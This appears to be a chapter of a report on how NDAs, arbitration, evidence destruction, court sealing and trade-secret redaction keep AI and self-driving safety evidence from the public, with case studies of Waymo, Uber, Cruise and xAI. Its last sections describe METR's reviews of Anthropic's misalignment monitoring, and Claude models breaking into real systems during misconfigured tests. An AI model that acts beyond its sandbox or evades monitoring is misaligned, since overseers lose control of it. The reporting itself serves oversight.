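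OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. A LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message. The writer was speculating, but outsiders could not check because anyone OpenAI had left out would still have had to keep quiet.

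Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of July 1, 2024, that refers to the formal complaint. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI NDAs Barred Staff from Airing Safety Risks, Say Whistleblowers* (2024) reports that the letter accused OpenAI of making staff waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, which the SEC pays to people whose tips lead to large penalties.

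The complaint had a sound legal basis if the whistleblowers described the contracts accurately. An SEC rule forbids obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The SEC has enforced the rule against private companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Grassley (2024), the senator behind the AI whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman on August 1 that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding, so the complaint remains an allegation.

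The agreements that departing staff sign at the leading AI companies are private, so their terms in 2026 are hard to establish. OpenAI was not the only company to use such terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its separation agreements had included them. He said that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Those promises are voluntary, but California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. The law does not give anyone a right to report those risks to journalists.

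A private contract also cannot excuse a witness from a subpoena, so a former employee who signed one could still have to testify in a case like Musk v. Altman. Before any subpoena, though, the agreements make it harder for lawyers and reporters to find out whom to ask.

### Arbitration

Many employment contracts include a clause that requires both sides to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most of these clauses. Lawyers call the arbitration mandatory when the employer makes the clause a condition of the job.

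An employee in arbitration still files a claim and usually gets some documents from the company, but there is no public case file, and reporters have no right to attend hearings. Discovery tends to be narrower than in court, and the parties have very few grounds for appeal. If Gruendel had taken his claim against Figure to an arbitrator instead of filing it in court, the public would probably never have heard his allegation about the refrigerator.

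Companies argue that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which is often true, and that a fired employee may get a hearing sooner. These advantages help the company and the employee, but not the people who work near the company's robots or use its chatbots.

Employers cannot force whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act into arbitration, which helps someone in Baig's position but not most AI safety staff. In 2019 California passed a law to stop employers from requiring arbitration, but the Ninth Circuit struck it down in 2023. Another California law requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on many employment cases, including the employer's name and who won. Outsiders can use this data to count a company's disputes, but not to learn what the employees had warned about.

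Waymo v. Uber could have ended up in arbitration. Google had started a private arbitration against Levandowski and Ron in October 2016, four months before Waymo sued. Uber then asked Judge Alsup to send Waymo's lawsuit to arbitration, citing the clauses in Levandowski's employment contracts. Alsup refused in May 2017 because Waymo was not suing under those contracts, and the Federal Circuit agreed. Google's arbitration award of about $179 million entered the public court record when a San Francisco judge confirmed it in March 2020, but most of the testimony behind it did not. The public can read Kalanick's texts largely because Alsup kept Waymo's lawsuit in court.

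### Telling an official or a lawyer about a trade secret

An engineer who wants to report a danger may need to show somebody confidential test data, and the employer could call that trade secret theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act addresses this problem by giving people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law in two situations, set out in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b).

In the first, the person discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In the second, the person includes the secret in a court filing made under seal. Someone who sues for retaliation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal unless the court orders otherwise.

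Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but under the federal act it cannot collect attorney's fees or extra damages meant to punish from an employee who never got the notice. Contractors and consultants count as employees under this provision, so the immunity covers some of the outside testers whom SB 53 omits.

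The immunity applies only when the engineer suspects a violation of law, but much of what worries safety staff at AI companies is legal. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, academics, or independent safety organizations. Because the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, a company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also does not excuse breaking into files that the engineer had no right to open.

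Whistleblower immunity does not necessarily end a case early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case in Massachusetts, an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit because nobody had yet established what he had taken or why. An engineer who follows the statute carefully may therefore still need to pay for a defense. The safest way to use a trade secret in court is under seal, so the law that protects whistleblowers also helps keep the evidence from the public.

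### When a company has to stop deleting

A company generally has no duty to preserve its internal messages until it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Before then, a developer can usually delete emails automatically after three months, or let its engineers discuss test failures on an app that erases their messages. The record of a near miss can therefore lawfully be deleted if nobody expects a lawsuit over it.

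Once a party has a duty to preserve evidence, destroying it or failing to keep it is spoliation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. The judge asks whether the party should have preserved the material, whether it lost the material by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether other discovery can restore or replace it. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge can order only the measures needed to repair the harm.

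The severe penalties are telling jurors that they may or must assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, and ending the case against that party. A judge can impose them only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence; even gross carelessness is not enough. Another provision, Rule 37(b), lets a judge punish a party that disobeys a discovery order.

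Rule 37(e) has a gap because it covers only lost evidence. Tesla's crash data in the Benavides case turned up later, so the rule would probably not have applied to Tesla's denials. The New York Law Journal notes that courts have been reluctant to punish discovery misconduct severely, but discusses WeRide v. Huang as a case in which the judge did.

### How AllRide destroyed its email

In November 2018, the self-driving car startup WeRide sued its former chief executive, Jing Wang, its former head of hardware, Kun Huang, and AllRide, the competitor they had gone to work for. WeRide alleged that Huang copied its source code and that AllRide used it in a car shown in a promotional video that October. Only months after AllRide's founding, the car seemed to drive without a safety driver, stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle.

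In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the amount of evidence that AllRide admitted destroying "staggering." AllRide destroyed much of it after he issued an injunction on March 22, 2019 that specifically prohibited the company from deleting relevant material.

| What disappeared | When | Explanation offered |
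|---|---|---|
| Nearly all email more than 90 days old on AllRide's server | Until June 2019, covering mid-2018 to March 2019 | The setting saved a few hundred dollars a month |
| Wang's first AllRide email account | After WeRide sued | He had decided to stop using it |
| The AllRide account of Wang's wife, who owned its parent company | After the injunction | A phishing attack |
| Laptops and email accounts of two former AllRide workers | From the end of December 2018 | Standard procedure when people left |
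| Internal messages on DingTalk, an app with a self-deleting mode | After the injunction | Wang found the app "more secure" |
| A MacBook that WeRide had issued to Huang | August 2018, before he returned it | It held personal photographs and tax returns |
| Huang's own MacBook | October 1, 2018, when he traded it to an Apple store for a gift card | None that Davila accepted |

Some of these explanations are plausible individually, because small companies try to save money and many employers wipe laptops when people leave. The timing is much harder to explain innocently, because Huang traded in a working computer on the day WeRide sent Wang a letter threatening to sue. Wang's second email account was in the name of "Jack," and his wife's replacement account was in the name of "Alice," although she had gone by Lauren for decades.

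AllRide also lost a very large number of emails. From 15 key people, it could collect only 85 to 582 emails a month for the period before March 2019, compared with 4,116 to 8,328 a month for the period that followed. AllRide's lawyers learned about the automatic deletion in June 2019 but did not tell the court until the night before a hearing in August. Meanwhile, WeRide was asking a magistrate judge to order AllRide to produce documents that no longer existed.

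The most useful documents among them were probably weekly reports in which AllRide's engineers listed the code they had worked on. Without those reports, nobody could determine how the car in the video worked. An AllRide engineer testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and decided whether to pass. WeRide's expert examined the code AllRide had handed over and concluded that it could not make such decisions. AllRide then said that the car had also relied on waypoints, which are coordinates set in advance, and that the company had not kept the waypoint files. One of AllRide's experts said the lane change would have been possible with the code, the waypoints and a remote control.

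If AllRide's account is true, the video may have relied on a pre-mapped route, as Tesla's 2016 video did. WeRide's theory was that the car could do what it appeared to do because it was running stolen code. Davila did not decide between the two accounts. He expressly declined to find that the code AllRide produced was a sham, and found only that it raised serious questions that no jury could now resolve.

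Davila found that the destruction was intentional. Employees gave a neutral forensic firm inconsistent information, so the firm could not tell whether AllRide chose the 90-day setting on purpose. Davila instead inferred intent from the whole pattern. He also found that Wang controlled AllRide and must have known. Courts disagree about how much proof a finding of intent needs, and Davila used the lower standard, more likely than not, while calling the question a close one. He held that Huang's duty to preserve evidence began on July 31, 2018, when WeRide ended his employment for recruiting its staff. Over the next two days, Huang searched the internet for "what is employee solicit and consequence."

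AllRide asked for a milder penalty, an instruction that jurors could assume the lost emails were unfavorable to AllRide if they decided it had deleted them to keep them out of the case. Davila thought the instruction would be useless because WeRide would still have no evidence to rebut AllRide's account. He struck the answers of all three defendants, ordered the clerk to enter default against them, and made them pay WeRide's costs for the motion and the related discovery. A defendant in default can no longer contest liability, and the court generally treats the complaint's factual allegations as admitted.

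This sanction was about as harsh as civil sanctions get, but it left the public without an answer about the car. Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020) reports that WeRide asked for more than $2 million in fees and costs, then settled on undisclosed terms before the court had fully resolved the request. Davila also initially issued his order under seal. In the public version, part of the expert's explanation of why the code did not match the video is redacted.

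### Privilege and protective orders

Most companies do keep their records, but their lawyers have several lawful ways to limit who reads them. One is attorney-client privilege, which usually works better than it did for the Stroz Friedberg report. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer that the brakes had failed may still have to answer a question about the brakes in a deposition, if the opposing lawyer knows enough to ask it.

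Companies can also ask for a protective order covering discovery material. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue one for "good cause," including to protect trade secrets. The two sides often write the order together. It typically lets each side mark its own documents as confidential, or as open only to the other side's outside lawyers, and a judge reviews the label only if someone objects. A plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to spend a client's money objecting, since the lawyer can already read the document.

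Courts intended these orders to protect privacy and business interests, according to *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard. The orders also speed up discovery, because a company that trusts the other side to keep documents private has less reason to fight over each one. But a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal describes how they became a formality that stops lawyers from sharing what they find with regulators or the public. Unless the order makes an exception, a lawyer who finds evidence of a dangerous defect may have to keep it from the agency that regulates the product.

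### The rules for sealing and what judges do

Keeping a document secret becomes much harder once a lawyer files it with the court. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit started from a strong presumption that the public may read court records. A party that wants to seal evidence attached to a motion for summary judgment must give "compelling reasons" supported by specific facts. Protecting a genuine trade secret can be reason enough, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits is not.

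Courts need only good cause to seal records attached to motions that have little to do with the merits, such as most arguments over discovery. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the use of this weaker standard in 2016, in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*. Drivers had accused Chrysler of selling vehicles with a faulty power module and asked for an emergency order requiring it to warn owners. The trial judge kept documents sealed under the weaker standard because that request could not decide the whole case. The appeals court held that the stronger standard applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits." A safety group that was not a party had intervened to get the documents, which shows that outsiders can challenge sealing if they know about it and can pay a lawyer.

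The federal court for the Northern District of California, which handled Waymo v. Uber and Musk v. Altman, adds its own rules. A party must ask to seal as little as possible and explain the harm that disclosure would cause. It cannot rely only on the document having been marked confidential under a protective order. In principle, these rules should make filed safety evidence fairly hard to hide.

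Judges have often not followed such rules. In 2019 Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of product liability suits that federal courts had consolidated over the previous 20 years, covering almost 250,000 individual death and injury claims. According to Claims Journal, it found that judges had sealed information relevant to public health and safety in 55 of them. Judges gave no explanation in 85 percent of the cases with sealed safety information, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Naked Capitalism's *How Judges Kill* (2019) also quotes the finding that judges in at least 31 of the 115 cases sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence, although confidential information rarely fills a whole legal brief.

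Levine (2019), one of the Reuters reporters, told Congress that some secrecy is legitimate, such as for medical records or the recipe for Coca-Cola. Most of the judges in the study may sometimes have had good reasons for secrecy but not written them down. Reuters also had to decide what was relevant to safety, presumably often without reading the sealed material. Its most dramatic claim is that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges allowed such sealing, but some of them would have been harmed anyway.

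The study is also only indirect evidence about AI companies, because it covered cases involving drugs, cars, guns and medical devices in courts across the country. The 12 combined ChatGPT suits resemble those cases in having many injured plaintiffs and one judge managing discovery. But they are in California's state courts, which have their own sealing rules, though they also presume that records are open.

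Settlements can make temporary secrecy permanent. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that nearly all large product cases end before trial, so the evidence often stays secret indefinitely. A settlement agreement can add a promise not to discuss the case, and protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's documents when the case ends. A grieving family may reasonably accept those terms, since its lawyers represent the family, not future users of the product. A private settlement can also keep an accusation from reaching a court at all. Uber settled privately with Jacobs, and his lawyer's letter became public only because federal prosecutors told Alsup about it.

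### Waymo v. California Department of Motor Vehicles

Companies also keep safety information from the public after giving it to the government. In early 2021 Waymo applied to California's DMV for a permit to deploy self-driving cars on public streets and answered the agency's follow-up questions. That October the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the records under the state's public records act.

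The DMV let Waymo black out whatever the company considered a trade secret. Techwire reports that the requester received records with major portions missing, including the full text of some of the DMV's own questions. The requester, whose identity never became public, objected. Waymo agreed to release a little more in January 2022, but the DMV said it would hand over everything unless a court stopped it, and Waymo sued the next day.

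According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022), the withheld material covered how Waymo's emergency backup works, how the company assesses and fixes the circumstances that lead to collisions, and how its cars handle certain conditions. "Crash data" is somewhat misleading, because the dispute was over Waymo's description of its own procedures, and California separately publishes reports of self-driving car collisions. But people who share the road with the cars might reasonably care more about those procedures than about any single crash.

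On February 22, 2022, Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court ruled for Waymo in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice." Chang wrote that Waymo had supplied detailed declarations and that she had no evidence of fraud or injustice, so she thought Waymo was very likely to win. She also thought that disclosure would greatly harm Waymo and that waiting would harm no one else.

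No one argued against the injunction. The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose it, and the requester never appeared, which the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identifies as an apparent key factor. A judge can hardly find that secrecy causes injustice if no one explains how. The ruling was also preliminary, which Engadget's headline, *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*, does not make obvious. The ruling shows how easily a company can win when no one challenges its claim, but it is poor evidence about whether emergency procedures are trade secrets.

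### xAI's challenge to the training data law

California's attorney general contested a similar argument from xAI. The state's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin said the law would help consumers "compare competing systems and services," according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

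xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short disclosure the next day that it said gave away no secrets. It argued that fuller compliance would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and subject it to rules too vague to follow. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its warning that enforcement would "gut the AI industry."

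Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026, to block the law while the case proceeds. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. Unlike Waymo, which had won with detailed declarations, xAI relied on what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

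xAI came closest with its free speech argument. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, which the state can do more easily than it can regulate other speech, and he found only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. He rejected the vagueness argument partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without any apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed. On November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The March ruling is therefore the latest, and like the one for Waymo it is preliminary. xAI could still prove with better evidence that it has secrets worth protecting.

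The practical stakes may be smaller than either side suggests. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AB 2013 does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be and contains no enforcement provision of its own. A developer might satisfy it with a page of generalities. CAIDP, a nonprofit that supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which makes it harder to believe that compliance would ruin xAI. The summaries would reveal nothing about how a company tests its models. The case matters more for its effect on other disclosure laws, because companies could use the same constitutional arguments against a requirement to publish test results.

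### Competition, security and privacy

The companies most often argue that disclosure would hurt them competitively. Slashdot reports that Waymo said releasing its secrets would undermine its investment and have a "chilling effect across the industry." The argument has some merit, because a competitor that could read exactly how Waymo's support staff help a car in situations it can't handle would save years of work. A company that expects its answers to leak may also tell a regulator as little as it can.

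The argument for secrecy is much weaker for information about failures. A rival learns a lot from a lidar design but fairly little from the number of times a car braked too late or the share of conversations in which a chatbot's safeguards failed. Publishing such figures might drive customers away, but trade secret law is supposed to protect information that is valuable to competitors, and a bad safety record is mostly valuable to the people at risk.

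Security is a better reason for secrecy, at least for some documents. If OpenAI published the exact prompts that got past its protections against biological weapons, someone could use them. A detailed account of how a robotaxi communicates with its operators during an emergency might also help an attacker. These risks justify removing the prompts or the technical details, but not hiding whether the company ran the test, when it ran it, or whether the model passed.

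Privacy can be a valid reason to seal records even when the company is the one asking. Adam Raine's family, for example, also wanted part of his conversations with ChatGPT to stay sealed. Courts can often protect privacy by removing names and personal details.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the xAI appeal, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building AI systems should not also be the ones "deciding what the public gets to know about them." The record in the Waymo case fits this argument, since the company chose the redactions and no one opposed them in court. A company has a reason to label too much as secret and is usually not penalized for doing so.

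SB 53 is meant to change this slightly for the safety documents that large frontier developers must publish. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the full text of a document redacted in 2026 should still exist if someone sues over it in 2030.

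## Court records compared with official and independent investigations

Sealing, arbitration and deleted messages keep a lot of evidence from the public, but it is hard to say how much a reader of court files misses. One way to find out is to compare a company's court files with an outside investigation of it from about the same time. The best example is Uber, which settled with Waymo on February 9, 2018. On the evening of March 18, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

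### What investigators found after the Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within the limits Uber had set on its braking. Uber had also designed the system to leave hard braking to the human operator when a crash could be softened but not avoided. The operator was streaming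 a television show on a phone and did not look up until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo had built collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car. Uber turned both off during self-driving tests without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little effort to counter "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

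The findings on supervision are the most damaging to Uber because the company already had the means to supervise its operators better. A camera inside each car recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked whether operators were watching the road. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least to slow down.

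Uber's record of earlier crashes looked less alarming. Reuters reported in November 2019, from documents the NTSB had released, that Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Uber could blame other drivers for most of these crashes, although a car that brakes unpredictably will also get hit from behind more often.

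### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had described a much worse situation five days before the crash. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that on March 13 he sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit and to other executives and lawyers. Gizmodo identifies the unit's head as Eric Meyhofer and another recipient as Jon Thomason, its vice president of software.

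Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018). SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller's claim that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". Smart Cities Dive adds that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take over every one to three miles. Miller also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one where a car drove onto a sidewalk.

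Miller thought some operators were poorly trained and proposed putting a second operator back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The NTSB later found that removing the second operator had made Uber's weak oversight more harmful.

The email is good evidence because Miller wrote it before the crash, without hindsight, and was about to leave for another job. Its figures are harder to accept, because damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, while the NTSB's list shows about two crashes a month. Miller may have counted scrapes that happened while people were driving, or Uber may not have recorded minor contacts as crashes. If Uber's records were incomplete, investigators who relied on them would have undercounted too.

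Miller's email is better evidence of what an operations manager could see by March 2018, and so of what executives could have found out earlier by asking, than of executives ignoring a warning. The executives had five days to act on it, three of them full working days, and few companies reorganize a test fleet that fast.

### Why the trade secret case missed all this

Almost none of this was in the public file of Waymo v. Uber, which included Levandowski's complaint about redundant brakes, the text about Otto's "close call", and a good deal about winning a race. A reader could have guessed from the file that Uber was in a hurry, but could not have learned that Uber's cars had one distracted operator each or that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

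Timing is part of the reason. Miller wrote the email a month after the settlement. Uber dropped the second operator no earlier than the fall of 2017, when the lawyers were preparing for trial and then arguing about the Jacobs letter.

The other gaps existed throughout the lawsuit but were unrelated to Waymo's claims about lidar. If Waymo's lawyers had asked for the videos of Uber's operators, Uber would have objected that they were irrelevant and probably won. Waymo may not have wanted the videos anyway. It was arguing that stolen technology had helped Uber catch up, and evidence that operators had to take over Uber's cars every few miles would have fit that argument poorly.

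Discovery is also poorly suited to finding what a company lacks, such as a safety plan. The company can't produce a plan that was never written, and a lawyer searching its documents for the word "lidar" would not notice that the plan was missing. The NTSB's investigators noticed that Uber had no safety plan because they compared its test program with what such a program ought to have, including people with a background in safety management.

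An injury suit would have covered how Uber ran its tests, but Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of March. That left the NTSB's investigation as the main public account of the testing.

Investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also have limits. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to change. After its report, it wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to recommend requiring companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. It could only say that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days" (NTSB, 2019). Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a damages suit over the accident, so a jury cannot hear the agency's conclusion about safety culture, and the plaintiff's lawyers have to prove it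 again with their own witnesses. Like an injury suit, an NTSB investigation normally starts only after a serious accident.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In 2021 NHTSA began requiring developers to report crashes involving self-driving cars. This requirement works only if the reports are truthful, which became the central issue in the case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Few people would have blamed Cruise for the initial collision, but it got into trouble for what it told officials about the dragging.

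Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm could not subpoena anyone or put witnesses under oath, but an employer can tell its staff to cooperate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on October 3, and that nobody at those meetings mentioned it. They had planned to let a video of the crash show it, but a bad internet connection interfered with playback. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but wrote that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to deceive them.

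California's DMV rarely needs a subpoena because it can suspend a company's permits. It suspended Cruise's on October 24, 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said it had learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride-hailing and robotaxi services, settled its inquiry for $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 because the company's written crash reports had left out the dragging.

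Federal prosecutors, who can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, went furthest. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions.

Quinn Emanuel's conclusion is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with Cruise's admission. The law firm was judging the intentions of many people across several meetings, while the criminal charge concerned one written report from the company. Cruise also negotiated the wording of its admission, as companies do in such agreements. Still, someone who read only the law firm's report would have concluded that Cruise had made "mistakes in judgment", and ten months later the company admitted to a crime. The firm deserves some credit for putting the number of employees who knew on the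 public record, which a company trying to conceal the matter would not have wanted.

The injured woman reportedly settled with Cruise in 2024, without a trial. As in the Herzberg case, most of what the public knows came from outside the civil courts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No federal agency investigates failures of AI models the way the NTSB investigates crashes. In 2026, however, AI developers began letting outsiders see a good deal of their internal practices. The most active of these outsiders is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

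Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, with some passages removed, and gives METR a fuller version. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined an unredacted report and commented on both the redactions and the argument. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disagreed more strongly with Anthropic. Anthropic had said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic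 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues examined whether a company's safety argument was sound. No lawsuit has produced a similar assessment of an AI developer. Musk v. Altman showed that people at OpenAI disagreed about whether a model needed a review.

The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal risk report, so they could not have found a problem that Anthropic's staff had missed or left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes in response to its comments without changing any conclusions.

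METR got much more access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but judged it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic's staff wrote that it seemed plausible they had exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was true, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two. Lawyers look for this kind of difference between public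 and private statements in discovery, and METR published its finding less than three months after the risk report came out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers mostly have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and perhaps stronger than usual here, since faster AI research is the danger METR was assessing. Still, a company that wants to seal evidence in court has to persuade a judge, at least in principle, whereas Anthropic could redact without anyone's approval. METR's protection was the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

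A report on companies' internal practices can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic made some of the most specific admissions of 2026 without a court order. Its August risk report disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was the report's most serious disclosure, although most press coverage led with something else. A plaintiff would normally have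 needed an injury to obtain such information through a lawsuit.

In July Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's original search of about 141,000 records of model activity had missed a batch. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company came across that batch, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

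The company's first account was incomplete. The company corrected it partly because outsiders were about to look, and METR did not have to find the problem itself. This is probably the best single argument for having outside assessors.

All four break-ins in the assessment happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the break-ins are weak evidence of what customers' versions would do. Anthropic also left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, but said it planned to assess the records from that testing too.

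Reports like these are more informative than most complaints and answers to complaints. But Anthropic chose the search method, the definition of a serious incident and the publication date, and readers cannot check any of these. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

### Assessors inside the companies

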